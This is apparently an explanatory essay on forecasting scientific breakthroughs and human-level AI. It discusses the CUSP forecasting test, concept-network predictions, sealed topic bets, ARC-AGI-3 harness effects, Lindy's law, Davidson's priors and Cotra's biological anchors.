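Bolder forecasters have done far worse. Luu's *futurist predictions* scored well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku a hit rate of 3%, noting that he relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology. This is one person's scoring, and futurists who write for the public have reason to choose exciting predictions over likely ones. Hit rates depend on how ambitious the forecasts were as well as how much the forecasters knew.

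### Forecasts of AI test scores

Unlike Simon and Minsky, experts on AI have recently underestimated how fast the field would advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

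One surprise does not show that a forecast of 2.3% was wrong, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI models reached on several other tests. They were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard were reasoning models, which first appeared two years after the tournament. Participants who extrapolated from the progress of 2022 did not account for them.

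### AI models as forecasters of science

Language models are trained on more of the literature than any specialist has read, and their forecasts are easy to test on past events. The training text ends at a certain date, the model's *knowledge cutoff*, so researchers can ask about events that happened afterwards. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a test called CUSP, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 advances between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from leading journals and widely read AI papers. To avoid testing a model on results already in its training text, they dated each advance by its first public appearance, often a preprint posted months before the journal article.

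They wrote four kinds of question about the advances and gave them to six models with cutoffs from October 2023 to August 2025. The table shows results for events after each model's cutoff.

| Question | Best model | Worst model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this happen by a given date? | 53% | 45% | 50% |
| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 79% | 43% | 25% |
| Propose a method (score out of 10) | 5.0 | 3.3 | – |
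| When will it happen? (median error) | 4 months late | 26 months late | – |

One yes-or-no question was whether researchers would find compounds that made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without further harming their breathing. A paper reported such compounds in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered that they would not be found by then, chose the wrong mechanism from a list, and predicted the discovery would come in November 2029.

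GPT-5.4 was the best of the six at choosing among methods, but it did much worse when it had to propose one itself. Its proposals were often workable, yet they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. A list that contains the right answer provides a lot of information, because someone who already knew the answer wrote it.

The poor yes-or-no scores may reflect how narrow the questions were, so they aren't clear evidence that models are particularly weak at forecasting. Wu and colleagues made the questions whose answer was "no" by altering details of real findings. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, even though those papers could have been in its training data.

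The design of the test partly explains why the models tended to predict dates too late. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, but the models did not have that information. If a model predicted a discovery for early 2026 and it still hasn't happened, the test doesn't count that error. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecasts of later events could be at most seven months too early but many years too late. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would appear to predict dates too late on such a test. Llama 3.3, one of the older models, was the worst at choosing methods and the best at predicting dates, which suggests that its good date score came from a tendency to predict near dates.

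Wu and colleagues also asked the models some questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, was 79.6%. They asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% the next month, earlier than any of them had predicted. This is one example, but the models made the same kind of mistake as the people in the 2022 tournament.

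People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison. Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. They also did better on methods and dates. But GPT-4o had the earliest cutoff of the six models, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, though some may have half-remembered a result. The comparison does show that it was possible to answer the questions from the evidence available.

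### Predicting links between ideas

Another approach predicts which ideas scientists will combine, but not what they will find. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) builds a network for each year of research on quantum computing. Each point is a concept, such as "quantum algorithm", and a line joins two concepts if enough papers that year dealt with both. A program trained on past networks predicts which pairs will be linked one to five years later, and how many papers will link them.

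One of its most useful clues is the number of neighbours that two concepts share. Specialised neighbours count for more, according to a measure called the Adamic–Adar index:

index = sum of 1 / ln(*k*) over all shared neighbours

Here *k* is the number of concepts linked to a shared neighbour. A neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 to the index, while one with 1,000 links adds only 0.14. Two concepts that both appear with a rare technique are more likely to become linked than two that both appear with "computer".

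Given one pair of concepts that will be linked and one that will not, the program gives the first a higher probability at least 95% of the time. It did about as well in robotics, advanced materials and brain implants. But most pairs never become linked, so even a good ranking can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 pairs will be linked, and that a program catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 pairs, and fewer than 1% of them will be linked.

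The program also gets credit for predicting that existing links between concepts will last, which is much easier than predicting new ones. For forecasts five years ahead, whether two concepts were already linked became the most informative predictor.

Maillart and colleagues say they forecast precursors of breakthroughs. They think a breakthrough needs a new combination of ideas, but only some combinations lead to one, and many disappear. They have not yet tested whether the links they predict lead to unusually influential papers. A link between two concepts also doesn't show what research on them will find. Fermi's papers had firmly linked "uranium" and "neutron" by 1936, but that link did not show that the nucleus could split. A concept that nobody has thought of has no links to other concepts, so the method is still subject to MacIntyre's argument about the wheel.

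### Sealed bets on growing topics

Companies and public agencies often publish lists of emerging research topics but rarely check them later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes rules for checking such forecasts. On 30 June each year, a forecaster names exactly twenty topics. A topic is a "champion" if the number of papers on it three years later is at least 100 and at least triple the number in the year before the forecast. It is a "failure" if the number has fallen by 30% or more. About one topic in 70 becomes a champion.

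Gracia applied the rules to biomedical papers for the years 2017 to 2022, which gives 120 places on the lists.

| How the topics were chosen | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Gracia's detector | 85 | 3 |

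Simple trend extrapolation, which picks the fastest-growing topics, found twelve times as many champions as chance, but also more than four times as many failures, because many topics that grow quickly soon decline. Burst detection, an established method that identifies sudden rises in the rate of publication, avoided most of those failures.

There are reasons to be cautious about the detector's result. Gracia developed the detector over several months while knowing how the topics had turned out, and his company keeps its design secret. He also discovered that a test of a revised version had used data from after the forecast date. He found that the detector's advantage held under nine changes to the definitions of champion and failure, but such checks cannot show that it will work on new topics.

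For that, he has sealed six lists of twenty topics and published a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that nobody can alter a list unnoticed. He will judge five in early 2029 and one in early 2030. He used the exact version that scored 85 only for the last two lists he sealed. If its past performance holds, about 14 of the twenty topics on each of those two should become champions, compared with four or five by chance.

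Gracia also compared the detector with eight research funders. For each funder, he took the candidate topics that its grants mentioned most often, up to twenty a year. Between 21% and 36% of these became champions, compared with 71% for the detector and 22% by chance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had the lowest rate, and the European Commission and Britain's main public funder had the highest.

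This does not show that the detector is better at choosing research. Funders want useful results, not more papers, and the topics that appear in most grants are often well established. Gracia also searched the grants for exact names, so he would have missed grants that described a topic in other words. The NIH had funded work on 56 of the detector's 63 champion topics before the detector listed them, typically almost five years earlier, but a funder with a large budget can support many topics early without knowing which will grow.

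Gracia also tested whether the early strength of the detector's signal could distinguish abandoned drugs from the rest. Among 125 experimental drugs, 16 of which had been abandoned, it did no better than chance. The detector could detect growing scientific interest in a drug but could not predict whether the drug would work.

### Which targets are forecastable?

Topic growth looks like the easiest of these targets to forecast, though the evidence will remain retrospective until 2029. Forecasting it is also the furthest from foreseeing a breakthrough, because a detector can only count papers that already exist. In 1985 it would have found almost no papers on copper-oxide superconductors, and by the spring of 1987 physicists had already noticed them without a detector. The method is most useful for discoveries that spread slowly after the first papers.

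Feasibility is easier to predict for a machine than for a finding. The military forecasters mostly asked whether engineers could combine or improve devices that already worked in some form, and a forecast could come true through any of several designs. In CUSP, the answer usually depended on one particular experiment, and neither general knowledge of the field nor a trend in its output helps much in predicting how a single experiment will turn out.

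Predicting when a breakthrough will happen is harder than predicting whether it is possible, because the forecaster has to be right about both feasibility and the pace of the work. The 14% success rate for long-range forecasts is a better guide to the accuracy of predicted dates than the 76% rate for forecasts of military technology. Recent predictions of AI test scores have repeatedly erred in the same direction, and forecasters can at least correct for errors of that kind.

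The content of a discovery is the hardest part to forecast. Models chose methods well only when the correct one was among the options they were given, and in real research nobody can supply a list that is sure to include it. Specialists and models can still list known approaches and estimate how likely each is to work. Those estimates should leave some probability for an approach that isn't on the list, but neither experts' nor models' track records show how much.

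## How long should we expect to wait for a missing discovery?

Many researchers who doubt that human-level AI is near think it depends on at least one idea that nobody has found or made to work. Forecasters can estimate the wait for such an idea from how often people have found comparable ideas, but their estimates vary widely depending on which ideas they count as comparable.

### What might be missing

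Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company called AMI Labs. In October 2026, he told a meeting in Seoul that large language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). AMI Labs is building *world models*, systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Its method predicts a simplified summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel.

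LeCun argues partly from the amount of data. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he puts all public text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, roughly the visual information a child receives in four years, and concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. A child awake for 11 hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years, so the comparison assumes just under two megabytes a second. Much of that is repetition, since each moment's view is almost the same as the last, and people born blind reach human-level intelligence without any visual information. LeCun's other evidence, that no robot can yet do what a cat can do, is harder to dismiss.

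The psychologist Gary Marcus has a different list. In a 2018 critique summarised in AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, he argued that deep learning needs too much data, transfers little from one task to another and finds statistical patterns where people learn abstract rules. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun now thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, though not language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

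Language models and people do differ in *data efficiency*, the ability to learn from few examples. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. That is a little over a billion bytes, tens of thousands of times less than the text on the internet. But if LeCun is right to count vision, children also learn from an enormous amount of data, and much of the apparent gap disappears. His argument therefore partly conflicts with Marcus's complaint about data.

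Both lists predate some recent progress, but *continual learning* is still largely missing. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, unlike a new employee, who learns from last month's mistakes. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this lack of lasting memory among the limits that LeCun's company hopes to overcome. Developers have partial substitutes, such as notes that a model writes and later reads, but researchers disagree about whether better notes would be enough.

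Even people who agree that an idea is missing can expect very different waits. LeCun has said that world models may take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune (2025). The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. One of his comparisons was gravitational waves. Einstein predicted them in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful detection method in 1967, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Brooks chose slow cases, and someone who chose nuclear fission would expect a much shorter wait.

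### The ARC-AGI-3 barrier

Supposed barriers in AI have sometimes fallen quickly. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI systems struggled to talk coherently in 2019, but were not twenty years away from succeeding. In July 2025, it gave the video game Pokémon as an example of a current failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, a year later, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one of the Pokémon games.

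ARC-AGI-3 is a better case to study because its designers said in advance what AI lacked. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the test, stated that the test "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out a game's rules and goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten people tried each game and at least two of them solved it completely on first contact.

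The score for each level, up to a cap slightly above human performance, is

(human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a typical person gets 25% for the level. Testers stop it after five times as many, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, and the first is worth only a fifteenth of a game's score. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, about what it would get if it completed only the first level of one game in every 13, using as many actions as a typical person.

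| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. On the standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. Its oldest messages also disappear as the game goes on. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old messages with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on that harness, far above its best score on the standard one.

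Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW did too, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. When GPT-5.6 came out, a blogger named Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put saturation at the end of the year. Extending the line predicted progress better than assuming there was a barrier.

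It is less clear which harness is the fairer test. ARC Prize thinks a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games on the standard one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the test, also accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as nobody built them for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that those settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Part of the apparent lack of ability was therefore due to the standard harness discarding the model's earlier thinking.

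Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

LeCun has said that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the broadest version of that claim, because Astra wrote down compact rules for unfamiliar games and used them to plan. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But LeCun's more specific claim is that the current approach fails on continuous, noisy data, and these games use a tidy grid of 16 colours. The test also doesn't cover learning that lasts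 from one month to the next. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is human-level AI.

An earlier test in the series, ARC-AGI-1, gives the sceptics some support. Chollet introduced it in 2019, and larger pretraining runs made little progress on it. Reasoning models first did well on it in late 2024, while models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. Progress required a new method, which took about five years to arrive.

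### Lindy's law

Alexander suggests *Lindy's law* as a default estimate for a process that nobody understands well, in another post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. Suppose you pass a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. You would be very surprised to see it erupt in the next hour. If it had last erupted ten minutes ago, you might well wait.

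The rule follows from assuming that you arrived at a random moment:

1. Something has lasted *a* years so far, and you are equally likely to see it at any point in its life.
2. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
3. It will end within *t* more years only if that share is at least *a* / (*a* + *t*).
4. The probability of this is 1 − *a* / (*a* + *t*), which equals *t* / (*a* + *t*).

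For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within an hour is 60/70, or 86%. For the first, it is about one in a billion. When *t* equals *a*, the chance is 50%, so the median wait equals the time that has already passed. The average wait is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long waits.

Alexander first uses Lindy's law to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off soon. He dates the current trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under this law, the chance that it ends within two years is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%.

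*New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same reasoning to the wait for a new idea. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. The paper dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within a little over five years. It argues that even someone who thinks human-level AI needs such an advance should not dismiss the possibility of getting it by the early 2030s.

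But the next advance as important as the transformer might solve a different problem. If human-level AI requires one particular discovery, 25% is too high unless most advances of that size would provide it. Someone who thinks continual learning is the obstacle should count only advances that could plausibly solve it.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers two other objections. The first is that later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones, but Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers usually makes up for that. The second is that a new idea may take years to become useful, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up, and that the computers needed for this now exist. His reply is plausible for an idea that runs well on the same chips, but less so for one that needs different hardware or data nobody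 has collected, such as recordings of robots handling objects.

### When should the clock start?

Lindy's law gives a precise answer once somebody has chosen what to time. Alexander's list of landmarks includes several other candidates.

| Latest comparable advance | Date | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 43% |
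| Transformer | 2017 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1967 | 5% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because larger advances should be rarer. But people disagree about how large an advance human-level AI requires, and there is no agreed way to measure the size of an idea. The estimate for the current trend is just as sensitive to the choice of starting date. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance that it ends within two years is about 13%. If reasoning models started a new trend in 2024, the chance is 50%. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point.

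The result also depends on which discoveries are on the list. The gaps between its discoveries are roughly 10, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Discoveries may be coming faster, or Alexander may have included smaller recent advances because they are fresh in people's minds. A list written in 1990 would probably have included expert systems and backpropagation, neither of which is on his. Someone applying Lindy's law in 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, would have expected an even chance of the next landmark by 1985, but on Alexander's dates it arrived in 2010.

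The assumption that we are observing at a random moment can also fail. A wedding guest is there because the marriage has just begun, so the guest should not conclude that an hour-old marriage has an even chance of ending within the next hour. Similarly, many people are asking about AI now because of recent discoveries, so the time since the last discovery is a poor random sample.

Suppose instead that discoveries arrive at a known, constant average rate, like calls to a switchboard. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then

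1 − e^(−*t*/*w*)

where *w* is the average wait. The time since the last discovery does not appear in the formula, so nine quiet years make the next discovery neither more nor less likely. With an average wait of nine years, the chance within three years is 28%, close to the 25% from Lindy's law. Over 45 years the two diverge, at 99% and 83%.

The difference comes from what the forecaster knows. If the rate is constant but completely unknown, a long quiet period suggests that it is low, and under standard assumptions the chance of a discovery within *t* years is exactly *t* / (*a* + *t*). A forecaster who knows of several past discoveries can estimate the rate directly. Alexander's list has five advances in the roughly 69 years after the first neural networks, which gives a 20% chance of another within three years. Counting only the three advances since 2010 gives 43%, so the estimate still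 depends on the choice of starting date.

### A field that has not yet succeeded

No one has built human-level AI, so there are no past arrivals to count. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counts failures instead. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not succeeded.

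Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *N* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 / (*N* + 2). Davidson treated each year as one attempt, which gave 64 failures by the end of 2020 and a 20% chance of success by 2036. Lindy's law, counted from 1956, gives the same answer, because 16 / (64 + 16) is 20%.

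Davidson rejects this figure. Before any attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first, so our isolated observer would have expected an even chance of human-level AI within a year of the field's founding. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting value. In the main version of his model, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/*X* and the field has failed for *N* years, the chance of success within the next *t* years is

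*t* / (*X* + *N* + *t* − 1)

Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers values between 100 and 1,000, based on how long other ambitious technologies took and how often inventions have transformed society. With *X* at 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

Under these assumptions, failure so far is weak evidence of a long wait. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the discovery to take centuries would not be surprised by a few decades without it. Anyone who now gives a very low chance of success must therefore have thought the problem extremely hard from the start.

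The other important choice is what counts as an attempt. Davidson also tried counting percentage increases in total research effort, and in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions put many more attempts in the years to 2036 and raised the central estimates to 8% and 15%, respectively. He averaged over several versions, allowed a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible, and arrived at a probability of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

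The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. If we update the calendar version to the end of 2026, the chance of success by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%, because the method counts six years of rapid progress only as six more failures. Davidson presents his result as a starting point that other evidence should change, and in 2026 most of the disagreement is about that evidence.

### One discovery or several

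The number of missing discoveries, and how they depend on one another, can matter more than the average wait for each. Suppose each discovery arrives at a constant rate, with an average wait of nine years (the age of the transformer, used only as an illustration). The chance that a given discovery arrives within five years is then 1 − e^(−5/9), or 43%.

If the goal requires two discoveries and researchers cannot start looking for one until they have the other, the chance is

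1 − e^(−5/9) × (1 + 5/9)

The subtracted part is the chance of making no discoveries or only one in five years, and the result is 11%. If any one of three independent routes would be enough, all three must fail for us to miss the goal, so the chance of success is 1 − e^(−15/9), or 81%.

| What the goal requires | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three discoveries | 81% | 96% | Over 99% |
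| One discovery | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| Two, pursued at the same time | 18% | 45% | 80% |
| Two, one after the other | 11% | 31% | 65% |

Two forecasters could agree on the pace of research and still give 81% and 11%, because one sees many ways around an obstacle and the other sees several obstacles that must all be overcome. A single new idea might supply several of the missing abilities Marcus lists, so his list doesn't necessarily describe separate obstacles. For example, an AI that learned continually might also need fewer examples for each new task.

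The 81% also depends on the three routes being independent. If they compete for the same researchers, so that each proceeds at a third of the speed, the chance falls back to 43%. If they all rely on something that does not exist yet, such as a new kind of training data, they may fail together.

Davidson also modelled goals that need several achievements in sequence. This made early success much less likely, but it hardly changed his estimate for 2036, because he treated the number of achievements already made by 2020 as uncertain. The illustration above assumes that none had been made.

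Faster research would shorten every wait in the table, whether the speedup came from more people or from AI systems doing part of the work. Halving the average wait to four and a half years would raise the five-year chance of two successive discoveries from 11% to 31%, which is still lower than the chance of a single discovery at the original pace.

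## How do forecasts of human-level AI handle unknown discoveries?

Waiting-time estimates treat a missing discovery as an event with its own probability. Most forecasts of human-level AI instead account for future discoveries through an average rate of progress, such as how fast researchers feel they are approaching their goal or how fast algorithms improve. Estimating that rate partly means guessing about ideas nobody has had yet, which has led to some of the largest forecasting errors.

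### How far have researchers come?

The economist Robin Hanson suggested asking experienced researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years, then assuming progress would continue at the same rate. A subfield that had covered 5% would need another 380 years. Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put the question informally to about 15 AI experts. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extended their answers in a straight line and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020.

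AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, about the years each had spent in their subfield. Their answers implied much shorter waits, except for those of the most experienced researchers.

| Who answered | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
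| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Hanson's experts, at least 20 years | About 15 | 372 years |

Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their subfield was speeding up. If they were right, a veteran's average included slower early years that a newcomer never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have seen.

Critics of the 372-year figure argue that it has absurd implications. Progress over those twenty years came with a huge increase in computing power, so a forecaster who extends that rate of progress for 372 years should also extend the growth in computing power. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, then after 372 years developers could train a model with roughly 10^53 times as much computation as in 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, took about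 10^23 operations, so the new model would use about 10^76. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate of 10^45 operations for all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation, and it is hard to see why engineers would need 10^31 times more.

A straight line is a poor fit when the main input grows exponentially. If a goal requires a million times today's computing power, and the available computing power doubles every year, researchers will reach it in about 20 years. After 17 years they will have only an eighth of the computing power they need, and a straight line through their progress would put the goal another 119 years away instead of three.

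Hanson could reply that human-level AI may require an idea nobody has had yet, rather than more computing power. A computer of any size might fail without that idea, so the absurd total would not be evidence against a long wait. But this reply also weakens his method, because a researcher can't say that a field has come 5% of the way without knowing the full distance, including the steps that depend on unknown ideas. AI Impacts adds that some of the subfields human-level AI needs may not exist yet.

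### Computers and brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He scaled up from the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He extended the trend in computer speed and projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010. If speeds doubled every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would have shifted the date by only about five years. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

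Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, explains the failure with three quantities: the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of only the first. Yudkowsky notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he expects the same to be true of how they use computation.

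In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fill part of the gap by estimating the cost of training a human-level system as well as the cost of running one. Her report is known as "biological anchors", and its main calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how large a neural network would have to be to do as much computation as a brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would need in training. The number depends on whether it must learn tasks that take seconds, hours or years.
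3. Combine these into the total computation for training with the methods of 2020, and average the result with other anchors, including the one from evolution.
4. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that total, how quickly computing will get cheaper, and how much more developers will spend.
5. Find the year when somebody can afford the training run.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

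Cotra's calculation accounts for undiscovered ideas mostly through the rate of algorithmic progress, and her estimate of that rate was her largest error. She assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put them at about 200%, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can improve narrow, well-defined tasks more easily than general ability. But efficiency at the frontier improved faster than it had on this old and fairly easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

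*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Cotra's report, reaching human-level AI required increasing it by about 12 powers of ten. At the growth rate she expected, 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years, which gives 2042. Her own median was later, partly because she did not expect fast growth in spending to last. Replacing only her figure for algorithms with Epoch's raises the growth rate to about 8.3-fold a year and brings the date forward to 2033. With Epoch's figures for everything, growth is 10.7-fold a year and the date is 2032. In 2023, Davidson added AI's own contribution to research to Cotra's model and got 2043. John Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch's numbers in 2025 and got 2030.

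Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treats Cotra's forecast as nearly successful but spoiled by one bad number. That is a little generous, because the corrected date matches what many people now expect, but nothing has happened yet to confirm it. A commenter suggests that social pressure had fixed a respectable answer in advance, so Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Alexander replies that she had almost no other study to use. The commenter answers that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 by changing about five other parts of the model, so she had room to choose. The report doesn't settle whether she would have done so, but a model with many adjustable parts gives its author many chances to arrive at a date that seems reasonable.

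### Would a new method make the estimate useless?

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to Cotra's report. He expected the first human-level AI to come from an undiscovered method, so the size of a brain-like network and the number of training examples might be the wrong quantities to estimate. He also noted that her median was thirty years away, which is how far away forecasts always put AI, according to a joke the writer Charles Platt had made decades earlier.

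Cotra's defenders reply that she estimated when one expensive way to build human-level AI will become affordable, and did not assume that present methods would get there first. They treat her date as a rough upper limit, because an unknown discovery could make human-level AI arrive sooner by providing a cheaper way to build it, but could not delay it.

But the expensive route sets an upper limit only if it leads to human-level AI. Yudkowsky doubted this in 2021, and suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against his guess, but developers also added reasoning training, so nobody has tested scaling alone. Astral Codex Ten finds that there has been no change of method as large as Yudkowsky had in mind, and that progress has mostly stayed measurable in effective compute. It also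 credits him with a sound argument for earlier dates, which is that either deep learning would succeed quickly or its slowness would give people decades to find something better.

### From task length to research speed

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, bases its forecasts on what AI systems can do instead of on the brain. It became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the near future by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later.

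The group's later model starts by forecasting an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It originally did this by extending METR's time-horizon trend, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift because the level that would indicate an automated coder is less uncertain.

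An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift from an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing his inputs shows which of them matters most.

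| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | March 2030 |

Neither input is well known. In staff surveys at Anthropic, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them. METR's trials with programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) considers this result unreliable and probably too low, because more and more programmers declined to join a study that required them to do some tasks without AI.

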